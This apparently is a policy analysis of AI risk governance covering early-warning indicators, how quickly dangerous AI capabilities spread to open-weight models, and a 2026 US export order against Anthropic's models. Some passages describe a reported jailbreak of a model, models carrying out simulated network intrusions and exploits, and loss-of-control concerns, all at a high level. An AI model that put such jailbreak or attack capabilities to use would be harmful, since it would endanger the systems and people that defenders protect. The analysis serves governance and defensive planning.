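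Both exceptions could apply to AI. The attack on power grids in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a shock from outside the grids, and AI may well change faster than institutions do. Slower recovery from small blackouts could still show that a society was becoming fragile, but not when an attack would come. The national crises in *Candidacy and Trigger* are also discouraging, because they came without a measurable approach to a threshold.

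In a passage quoted in Kloor's *Just Before Collapse* (2009), Scheffer and colleagues write that researchers may find the thresholds of systems whose transitions they can observe repeatedly, such as lakes and fields. By contrast, nobody has observed a global society collapse because of AI, and the first such collapse could not be used to calibrate a warning for the next.

### What banking crises teach about warnings

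Banking crises are a better comparison in this respect, because economists have many of them to study. One well-known warning indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to national output and its long-term trend. If credit were 165% of output and the trend were 150%, the gap would be 15 percentage points. A large gap suggests that people and companies have been borrowing unusually heavily.

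To test the credit-to-GDP gap as an indicator, economists choose a threshold, treat any larger gap as an alarm, and count the alarm as correct if a crisis follows within three years. The results were good enough for regulators to adopt the measure. In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis explain that the international banking rules known as Basel III use the gap to guide when banks should build up extra capital. They accept that many criticisms of the gap have merit, including doubts about how well it works in emerging economies.

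The gap's usefulness depends on which credit it counts. The business magazine CFO reports that, before the 2008 crisis, a version based only on bank lending gave no warning in Britain. A version covering all credit clearly showed the boom, because much of the money had come from outside the banks. The broader measure also detected a larger share of 33 crises without raising more false alarms. An AI monitor could miss risk in the same way if it counted only the models that regulated firms buy and not those their suppliers use.

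Economists still disagree about how to calculate the long-run trend in the credit-to-GDP ratio. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used nearly 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best smoothing setting was much lower than the usual one. If economists haven't settled such a basic choice after so many crises, a threshold for AI risk would at first be little more than an informed guess.

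### The problem of false alarms

Whoever sets a threshold has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more crises, a trade-off that the Bank for International Settlements explains in *Evaluating EWIs* (2018). False alarms are especially common when crises are rare. Suppose crises occur in 2% of years, and an indicator catches 80% of them but also gives an alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 1,000 years, the results would be:

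| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 alarms, 16, or about 14%, would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it catches the same number of crises, the indicator could give a false alarm in only about 1.6% of calm years.

A network of monitors makes accumulating risk harder to measure because it produces more false alarms. If ten sector monitors each had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year with no real danger, and their errors were independent, there would be a 65% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Acting only when three or more monitors raised an alarm would cut this to about 7%, but could miss a danger that began in one sector.

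An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the example, it raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 2% to 14%, which is enough to justify a minor precaution, such as testing backup systems. It is a much weaker reason to halt the development of a frontier model, because the authority would impose a large burden and would usually turn out to be mistaken. After several false alarms, officials might also start to ignore the monitors.

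### How would anyone know that AI was the cause?

Even a clear and worrying trend may have little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total that workers, companies and property owners earn from production. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share was below half. Mass unemployment and extreme inequality are part of Kasirzadeh's scenario, so a monitor of accumulative risk would very likely track this share.

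The fall is consistent with AI replacing workers, but nobody has established that it did. Labour's share can also decline because large companies gain market power, unions weaken or employers move work abroad. It can fall even while pay rises. If workers and owners each started with $50 of income, and pay then grew by 3% while other income grew by 6%, labour's share would drop from 50% to 49.3%.

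AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Chipmakers and cloud companies have earned large profits from data centre construction, and those profits count as income that does not go to employees. Anyone who attributed the whole decline to automation would overestimate its effect and might recommend the wrong policy.

Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would give better evidence. If labour's share of income fell mainly at the early adopters, and only after they adopted AI, then AI would be a more likely cause. The comparison could still mislead if those firms were already becoming more profitable for other reasons. AI outages are closer to an experiment because they remove access for many users at once, for reasons unrelated to the users' businesses, though they reveal only short-term effects.

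The certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do. It can support people who have lost their jobs, or strengthen a fragile power grid, without knowing how much AI contributed to these problems. If it wants to restrict AI models because labour's share of income is falling, it needs good evidence that the models caused the fall and that restricting them would help.

### The data that would settle the question

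Better data could show whether AI is making society more fragile. Most of the necessary information is scattered among companies and regulators, or nobody collects it.

| Question | Data needed | Evidence for accumulation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sectors share hidden dependencies? | A register of critical services, the AI providers behind them and how long each service could run without its provider | More services come to depend on the same few providers | Services have separate backups that work when tested |
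| Do disruptions spread between sectors? | The time, cause and extent of failures and near misses, with figures on how much each sector uses AI | Failures in one sector increasingly lead to failures in others | Failures cluster no more than they did before |
| Is society recovering more slowly? | Recovery times from similar disruptions over many years | Recovery takes longer | Recovery times stay the same or fall |
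| Is AI responsible? | Dates when organisations adopted AI, with results before and after | Problems grow mainly where AI use has grown | Organisations that use little AI have the same problems |

Monitors would also need to commit to an indicator and a threshold in advance and publish every alarm, including false ones. Otherwise they could search old records after a crisis and find something that seemed to predict it. Forecasting platforms offer a useful model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses questions from one of them, Metaculus, to study whether AI models make the same forecasting errors and pass them on to people. Every question has objective criteria for its answer, so researchers can eventually tell which forecasts were wrong. A monitoring agency could ask equally precise questions, such as whether a failure at one AI provider will disrupt three or more sectors within the next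 year.

A crisis with a 2% chance of occurring each year happens on average once every 50 years, which is far too rare to calibrate a warning. Monitors would have to learn from smaller disruptions and assume that larger ones follow a similar pattern. No amount of monitoring data could show that a collapse would be permanent. The register of dependencies would be the most practical place to start, because it records facts that companies already know or can find out. It would also help regulators prepare for an ordinary outage, even if Kasirzadeh's larger hypothesis proved wrong.

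## How long a dangerous capability stays scarce

Restrictions on a dangerous AI capability work only while few people can reproduce it. A government has a strong reason to guard the chips and weights behind the capability if everyone else would need ten years to reproduce it. If they would need only ten months, the same restrictions gain much less time, and hospitals and power companies need to start preparing almost at once. The case for open release also depends on this delay, since publishing a model adds less danger if others could soon build one like it.

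### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most capable systems of the day, whatever they can do, while a fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

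Regulators can keep up with the frontier because the best models keep getting more expensive, so only a few companies can afford to compete. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. But any given capability gets cheaper over time. Terrorist misuse requires only a fixed level of capability, because a group that wants to make a pathogen needs a model that is good enough for the task, even if better ones exist.

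Toner imagines a history of nuclear weapons in which engineers keep finding ways to build a bomb from less uranium at lower enrichment. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI resembles this imaginary history more than the real one. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an even shorter lag, based on an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less.

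The distinction also affects compute thresholds. A threshold that officials can only raise, like the FRONTIER Act's, suits a rule aimed at the most advanced models, but it would gradually miss more of the models with any particular dangerous ability.

### Why the cost falls

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost to better chips and better algorithms. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

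*p* = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(*i*))

where *fₕ* converts dollars into computation and *fₐ* converts computation into performance. An improvement in either one makes the same result cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

Suppose a large company, a small company and an individual each spend a constant amount on training. The large company reaches a dangerous capability first. As training becomes more efficient, the small company can reach it on the same budget, and later the individual can too. By then, the large company can train a much more capable model on its own budget. Pilz and colleagues call the first effect the "access effect" and the second the "performance effect". The leaders can therefore stay ahead while their old capabilities spread. In practice, they have also increased their spending faster than others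 and kept more of their methods secret.

Companies with the best models can use their lead for defence, since they may find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. But even an excellent model may not help them find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker one. Some dangerous abilities may never be scarce. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, far below every threshold in current law, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

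### How fast the cost falls

If a capability first costs *C₀*, and its cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until it costs *C₁* is

*t* = log(*C₀* / *C₁*) / log *r*

A capability that first costs $100 million would cost $1 million after about four years if costs fall threefold a year, and after two years if they fall tenfold.

Researchers disagree about which rate is more accurate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses an estimate based on the price of running open-weight models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. In that estimate, better algorithms cut the price by a factor of about 3.2 a year and better hardware cut it by a further factor of 1.3, for a combined factor of about 4.2.

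Training costs may be falling faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computation needed to train a model of fixed ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far. Its estimate is a twentyfold fall over the following year, with a range of two to 200. Costs also fall because chips improve, with a dollar spent on them buying about 1.5 times as much performance each year, according to Epoch AI.

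| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost, including chips | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 4.2 times | 3.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 15 times | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, expected rate | 30 times | 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI, high end | 75 times | 1.1 years |

The October figure measures the price of using a model, so it applies only roughly to training. The training estimates are weak because companies seldom disclose how much computation they use, and because a developer can tune a model to do well on the tests that researchers use to judge ability. For comparison, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a fall of two to six times a year from better algorithms alone.

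Small groups may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computation in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, the computation needed for a given capability would fall more slowly as the necessary training run gets smaller. The evidence for large models is limited, however, because the paper extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP.

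Companies that are behind can also train on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that the technique can reduce the computation a company needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It adds that developers can make such copying harder by offering their best models only to selected customers. Limiting access could therefore slow even rivals who never steal weights, which makes restrictions somewhat more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on well-known techniques suggests.

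### How far behind are open models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model without paying to train it. The most useful measure of scarcity is therefore how long open models take to match closed ones.

In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields, from mathematics to cyberattacks (CAISI, 2026). CAISI gave each model it compared a single ability score, much as an exam board might grade students who had answered different questions. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

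CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's cyber skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI publishes a general index of ability and released a separate cyber comparison in October.

| Evaluation | Open model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
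|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, from release dates |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
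| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The two institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together shortly after its release in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't give a lag in months, but places the model above GLM-5.2 and well below the best American ones. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the ESRB also cited, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

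Averages may understate the danger, because a criminal who can make ten attempts needs only one to work, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten. The simulation had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so a real network would be harder to break into. In another test, Kimi K3 failed to gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in all 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average.

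### Why the estimates differ

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. DeepSeek's own results put its model two months behind rather than eight. Some tests are too easy to separate the leading models. On a set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on abstract puzzles that developers could not fully see in advance, they scored 46% and 79%.

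*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers trained on the public questions, deliberately or not. It may also be because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. Such faults cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled.

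When progress comes in jumps, an open model can also be much less capable than the leading models despite trailing them by only a few months. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months, which corresponds to eight points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Evaluators disagree about the trend as well. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber skills for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap in general ability has grown since January 2025. Both could be right, because cyber skill is only one part of general ability.

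All these measurements show how long ago frontier models had the abilities that open models have now, but a government usually wants to know when open models will reach today's frontier. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The American developer whose findings the House committees cited in September suggests that open models took about five months to catch up in one skill, building complete attack tools.

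The real gap may also be longer than the public one, since most comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. If developers told the government what those models could do, defenders could start preparing earlier. The June executive order allows up to 30 days of early access, a useful addition to a lag of four to eight months.

### Computing capacity stays scarce for longer

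Chinese developers have kept fairly close to the frontier with far less computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, at 1.5 million. On those estimates the Chinese site has about 5% of the American one's capacity, though a comparison listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026 put it at about 7%.

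Epoch AI expects this kind of gap to last. It projects that Huawei's site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion data centre should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and its chips do less with the memory they have. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will produce in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

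Software spreads faster than hardware because copying a file is much easier than manufacturing a chip. Controls on chips can therefore limit who trains the largest models and how many copies and experiments they can run. Toner considers export controls realistic for this purpose, since frontier training may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but useless for keeping eight chips out of somebody's basement. A terrorist group also doesn't need a data center like Colossus 2 if it can download a model that a Chinese company trained at a much smaller site.

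### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available the "adaptation buffer" and recommends using it to prepare. She counts it from when people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it. If testers foresee a capability three months before its release, and open models match it seven months after release, defenders have ten months.

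For cyberattacks, Toner suggests that governments use the time while a capability is scarce to teach infrastructure operators about the coming threat and help them change their security practices. Developers could build defensive tools with the best available models, so that ordinary security software gains new abilities before attackers do. Officials could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

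Many of these projects take longer than the lag. The ECB gave banks nearly four months just to write their action plans, and those banks have far more money and staff than most hospitals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites one critic of open release who said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

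Even frequently updated software may be briefly exposed to attack. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The fixes were public, so the model could work backward from them to the flaws. It succeeded for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Hendrycks and colleagues had used another browser, Chrome, as their example of easily defended software. Faster updates would help, and browser makers could probably arrange them much sooner than a power company could replace its control systems.

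Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun, because developers' tests suggested that models would soon help novices create known pathogens. It is hard to tell how much of that buffer remains. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it shows that the model has weaker safeguards, not that it could help someone make a weapon.

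### Where adaptation may fail

Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not always be enough. If AI advances very quickly, governments might face several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict. She writes that she would not "particularly like our chances" in that case. Buffers for different dangers would overlap, and the same officials and engineers would have to deal with all these dangers. A new technique could also suddenly make already downloaded models better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

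She also does not apply the argument to loss of control. People have often adapted to criminals having powerful tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. She treats supervision of the frontier as a separate matter, so her case against nonproliferation does not extend to central oversight.

Loss of control might not remain a risk only at the frontier, though. Once one company could build a superintelligence, falling costs would eventually let others build one too. This is a serious problem for the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, which bans most training above 10²⁴ FLOP. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the rate they cite, a capability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP would fit under the limit in about two years. At the twentyfold rate that MIRI later expected, it would take about nine months. The draft's ban on research into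 better training methods would have to slow progress a great deal for the limit to remain effective.

### When a few months are worth the cost

Supporters of nonproliferation can accept most of this and still want restrictions. Toner thinks Hendrycks and colleagues hope to stop the spread of dangerous AI indefinitely, but they describe the controls as a way to gain time for defences. She says other supporters, when pressed, often mean something more modest, such as delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two. She agrees with much of that, and her own proposal includes limited efforts to postpone wide availability. She also values the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for a while.

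A short delay can matter a great deal if a defence takes a known amount of time to set up. Suppose a government needs nine months to set up screening of DNA orders, and open models will match a dangerous capability in six. Without a restriction, terrorists could have the model for three months before the screening works. A three-month delay would remove that gap, while a delay of several years would add little to the protection that screening provides. Pilz and colleagues likewise want governments to prepare early to restrict capabilities that heavily favour attackers.

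The case for delay is weaker for cybersecurity, because the defenders who would use the extra months often need the restricted model themselves. A delay that kept GLM-5.2 from criminals would also have kept it from Hugging Face's staff in July. Early access to closed models would reduce this problem only for the defenders who got it. Governments would also face the problem again with each new capability. Controls meant to hold a capability back for many years would have to cover ever smaller companies and computers.

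## The risks of concentrated and of divided authority

Someone has to decide when a dangerous capability justifies a restriction and when to lift it. A single authority can decide within hours, which is valuable if open models will match the capability in a few months. But officials may use this power against people they dislike, or the authority may come to serve the companies it supervises (regulatory capture). One bad decision can affect every user at once, and other countries come to depend on a government that does not answer to them.

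All four worries came up in June 2026, when the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models and then took part in deciding who could use OpenAI's next model.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection.

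On the night of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. At least five other companies also called the administration that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to the Anthropic source, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

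The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg News saw a copy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic must obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that he did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

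Lutnick partly reversed himself in a second letter on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as finding "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos. The letter exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

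### Why the government acted

Officials explained the order mostly to reporters and on social media. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes a senior official who called the controls "a last resort". Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives a different explanation, which concerns Mythos rather than Fable's safeguards.

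A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also disputes that the jailbreak was serious. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

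Anthropic has the better evidence on the jailbreak, because it named the models it tested and officials gave no comparable detail, though it has an obvious interest in the result. If the real concern was that someone in China had obtained Mythos, tests of Fable's safeguards would not resolve it. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered most.

Even the legal basis was unclear at first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order most likely relied on a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Specialists told the Miami Herald that export rules do not control remote access to a model, in which only its answers cross the border.

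### Customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the administration asked it to stagger the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. A preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

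OpenAI's public description was milder. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, executives said OpenAI had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but they could not say how the White House made its choices.

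OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after receiving what it called a green light. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the U.S. government but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He supported government testing provided the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The review was fairly quick, taking a few weeks, but outsiders could not judge whether it was fair because neither OpenAI nor the government published the criteria or the changes.

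Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the order's voluntary review (S&P Global, 2026). A company that has watched a competitor lose its main product overnight will probably volunteer for review. The government has so gained much of the power of a licensing agency without the procedures that a licensing law would normally impose.

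### Abuse of power

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the June letter arrived. It had asked the Pentagon to agree not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

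That designation rests on two statutes. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the part based on one statute and found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the part based on the other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems.

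This history made people suspect that the June order was retaliation. Sacks denied any connection, and an administration official told Axios that competing models had not reached Mythos's level of ability. That is a plausible reason for treating Anthropic differently, and the requests to OpenAI two weeks later suggest that the administration's concern extended beyond one company. The charge of retaliation remains unproven, but it would have been much easier to assess if the administration had published an explanation in June.

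A supervisor that also wants to use a model has a conflict of interest, whatever its motives. The same government that can block Anthropic's sales has pressed the company to drop limits on military use. If a future administration wanted a developer's help with domestic surveillance, the developer would understand that refusing could put its next release at risk, even if no official said so. Central oversight meant to make AI safer could therefore help a few officials control everyone else.

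### Capture by the companies

Sacks has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by stirring up fear of AI to obtain rules that favour it. The events of June don't fit that accusation well, since Anthropic suffered most from the government's action. But on the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Large companies can usually afford such a process more easily than small ones.

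Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. After the order, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Because the scale looks sensible and governments have no agreed alternative, officials may end up judging the companies by a standard the companies wrote.

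Chips are a more troubling case. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. Commerce Department agents also spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department, Lau and colleagues report, citing the New York Times. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced him, but have not established that they did. Lutnick also decided which companies could use Mythos, so any favouritism in one area would cast doubt on his decisions in the other.

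### A single point of failure

Kessler told the House committee that no other department had reviewed the June letter because the law did not require a review. When the Commerce Department considers an ordinary licence application, the State, Defense and Energy departments take part. Commerce therefore faced fewer checks when it imposed a worldwide licence requirement than it would have in ruling on a single application under that requirement.

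If the decision was a mistake, nobody could avoid it by choosing a different regulator. Bracy reports that nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote to the administration that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The order did not restrict American companies, but they lost access along with foreign ones.

Since June, organisations that depend on Fable have needed a backup in case the US government intervenes or Anthropic's servers fail. Using several American suppliers would protect them less against government intervention than against server failure, because the US government has authority over all of those suppliers.

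### Dependence on Washington

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals were piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit that such an off switch would damage both American AI companies and the economies that rely on them, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

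Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. He sees the order as a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, made with the only tool officials had, and argues that a White House intent on coercing its allies could do so with less harm to itself. But he also reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked Washington to guarantee future access to American chips and models and did not get even an informal promise. Even if officials had good intentions in June, that gives little assurance to a hospital that may rely on the model for years.

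European researchers disagree about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants joint investment in European models and chips, on the scale of the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could compete with Mythos and would rather secure access through contracts and trade policy. Many businesses have so far stayed with American providers because they offer better performance, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

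The order of 12 June may have pushed some customers away, but the available usage figures can't show how many. Dawn reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of that period came before the order. Open models were already gaining because closed ones were getting more expensive, and OpenRouter's users find it unusually easy to switch.

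### When no one is in charge

The events of June also show that when authority is divided, a company cannot easily tell whose approval is enough. Anthropic says it had spent ten weeks working with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on the government's new approach to frontier models. Some part of the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. Yet Anthropic did not learn that the administration considered the model unacceptable until three days after its public release. With GPT-5.6, two White House offices made the request, while Lutnick pressed Altman to get other agencies' agreement, according to SAN.

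American financial supervision before 2008 is a well-documented example of what regulators can miss when authority is divided. The insurance group AIG had sold a huge volume of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. State regulators supervised its insurance companies, but a law passed in 2000 had removed most such swaps from the authority of the federal markets regulators. Because AIG owned a small savings bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which specialised in mortgage lenders, supervised the group as a whole.

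When house prices fell, AIG's trading partners demanded cash it did not have. The government eventually committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. The agency's former director told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that even in September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability was. Each of several regulators had a legitimate but partial view of the company and could assume that somebody else understood the rest.

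Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, had two federal supervisors and still failed. The Office of Thrift Supervision was in charge, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured the deposits. The FDIC thought the bank was in worse condition than the thrift office did, but the thrift office resisted its requests to take part in examinations. They did not settle their disagreement over the bank's rating until September 2008, about a week before it closed. The agencies duplicated some of each other's work, and neither could act on it promptly.

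Divided supervision also encouraged capture. Banks could switch regulators by changing their type of charter, and they paid fees to the regulator they chose. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the thrift office's revenue, according to a 2010 report by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC. That gave the office a financial reason to be lenient. This case weakens the argument that having many AI regulators would protect against capture, because a company that can choose its regulator needs to capture only one.

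A single supervisor can also fail. Britain had put banks, insurers and markets under one Financial Services Authority, but several of its largest banks still needed rescuing. It had split responsibility for the stability of the whole system between that authority, the central bank and the Treasury. The number of agencies matters less than whether someone has the job of watching how separate risks combine, since a single agency can neglect that job as easily as several can.

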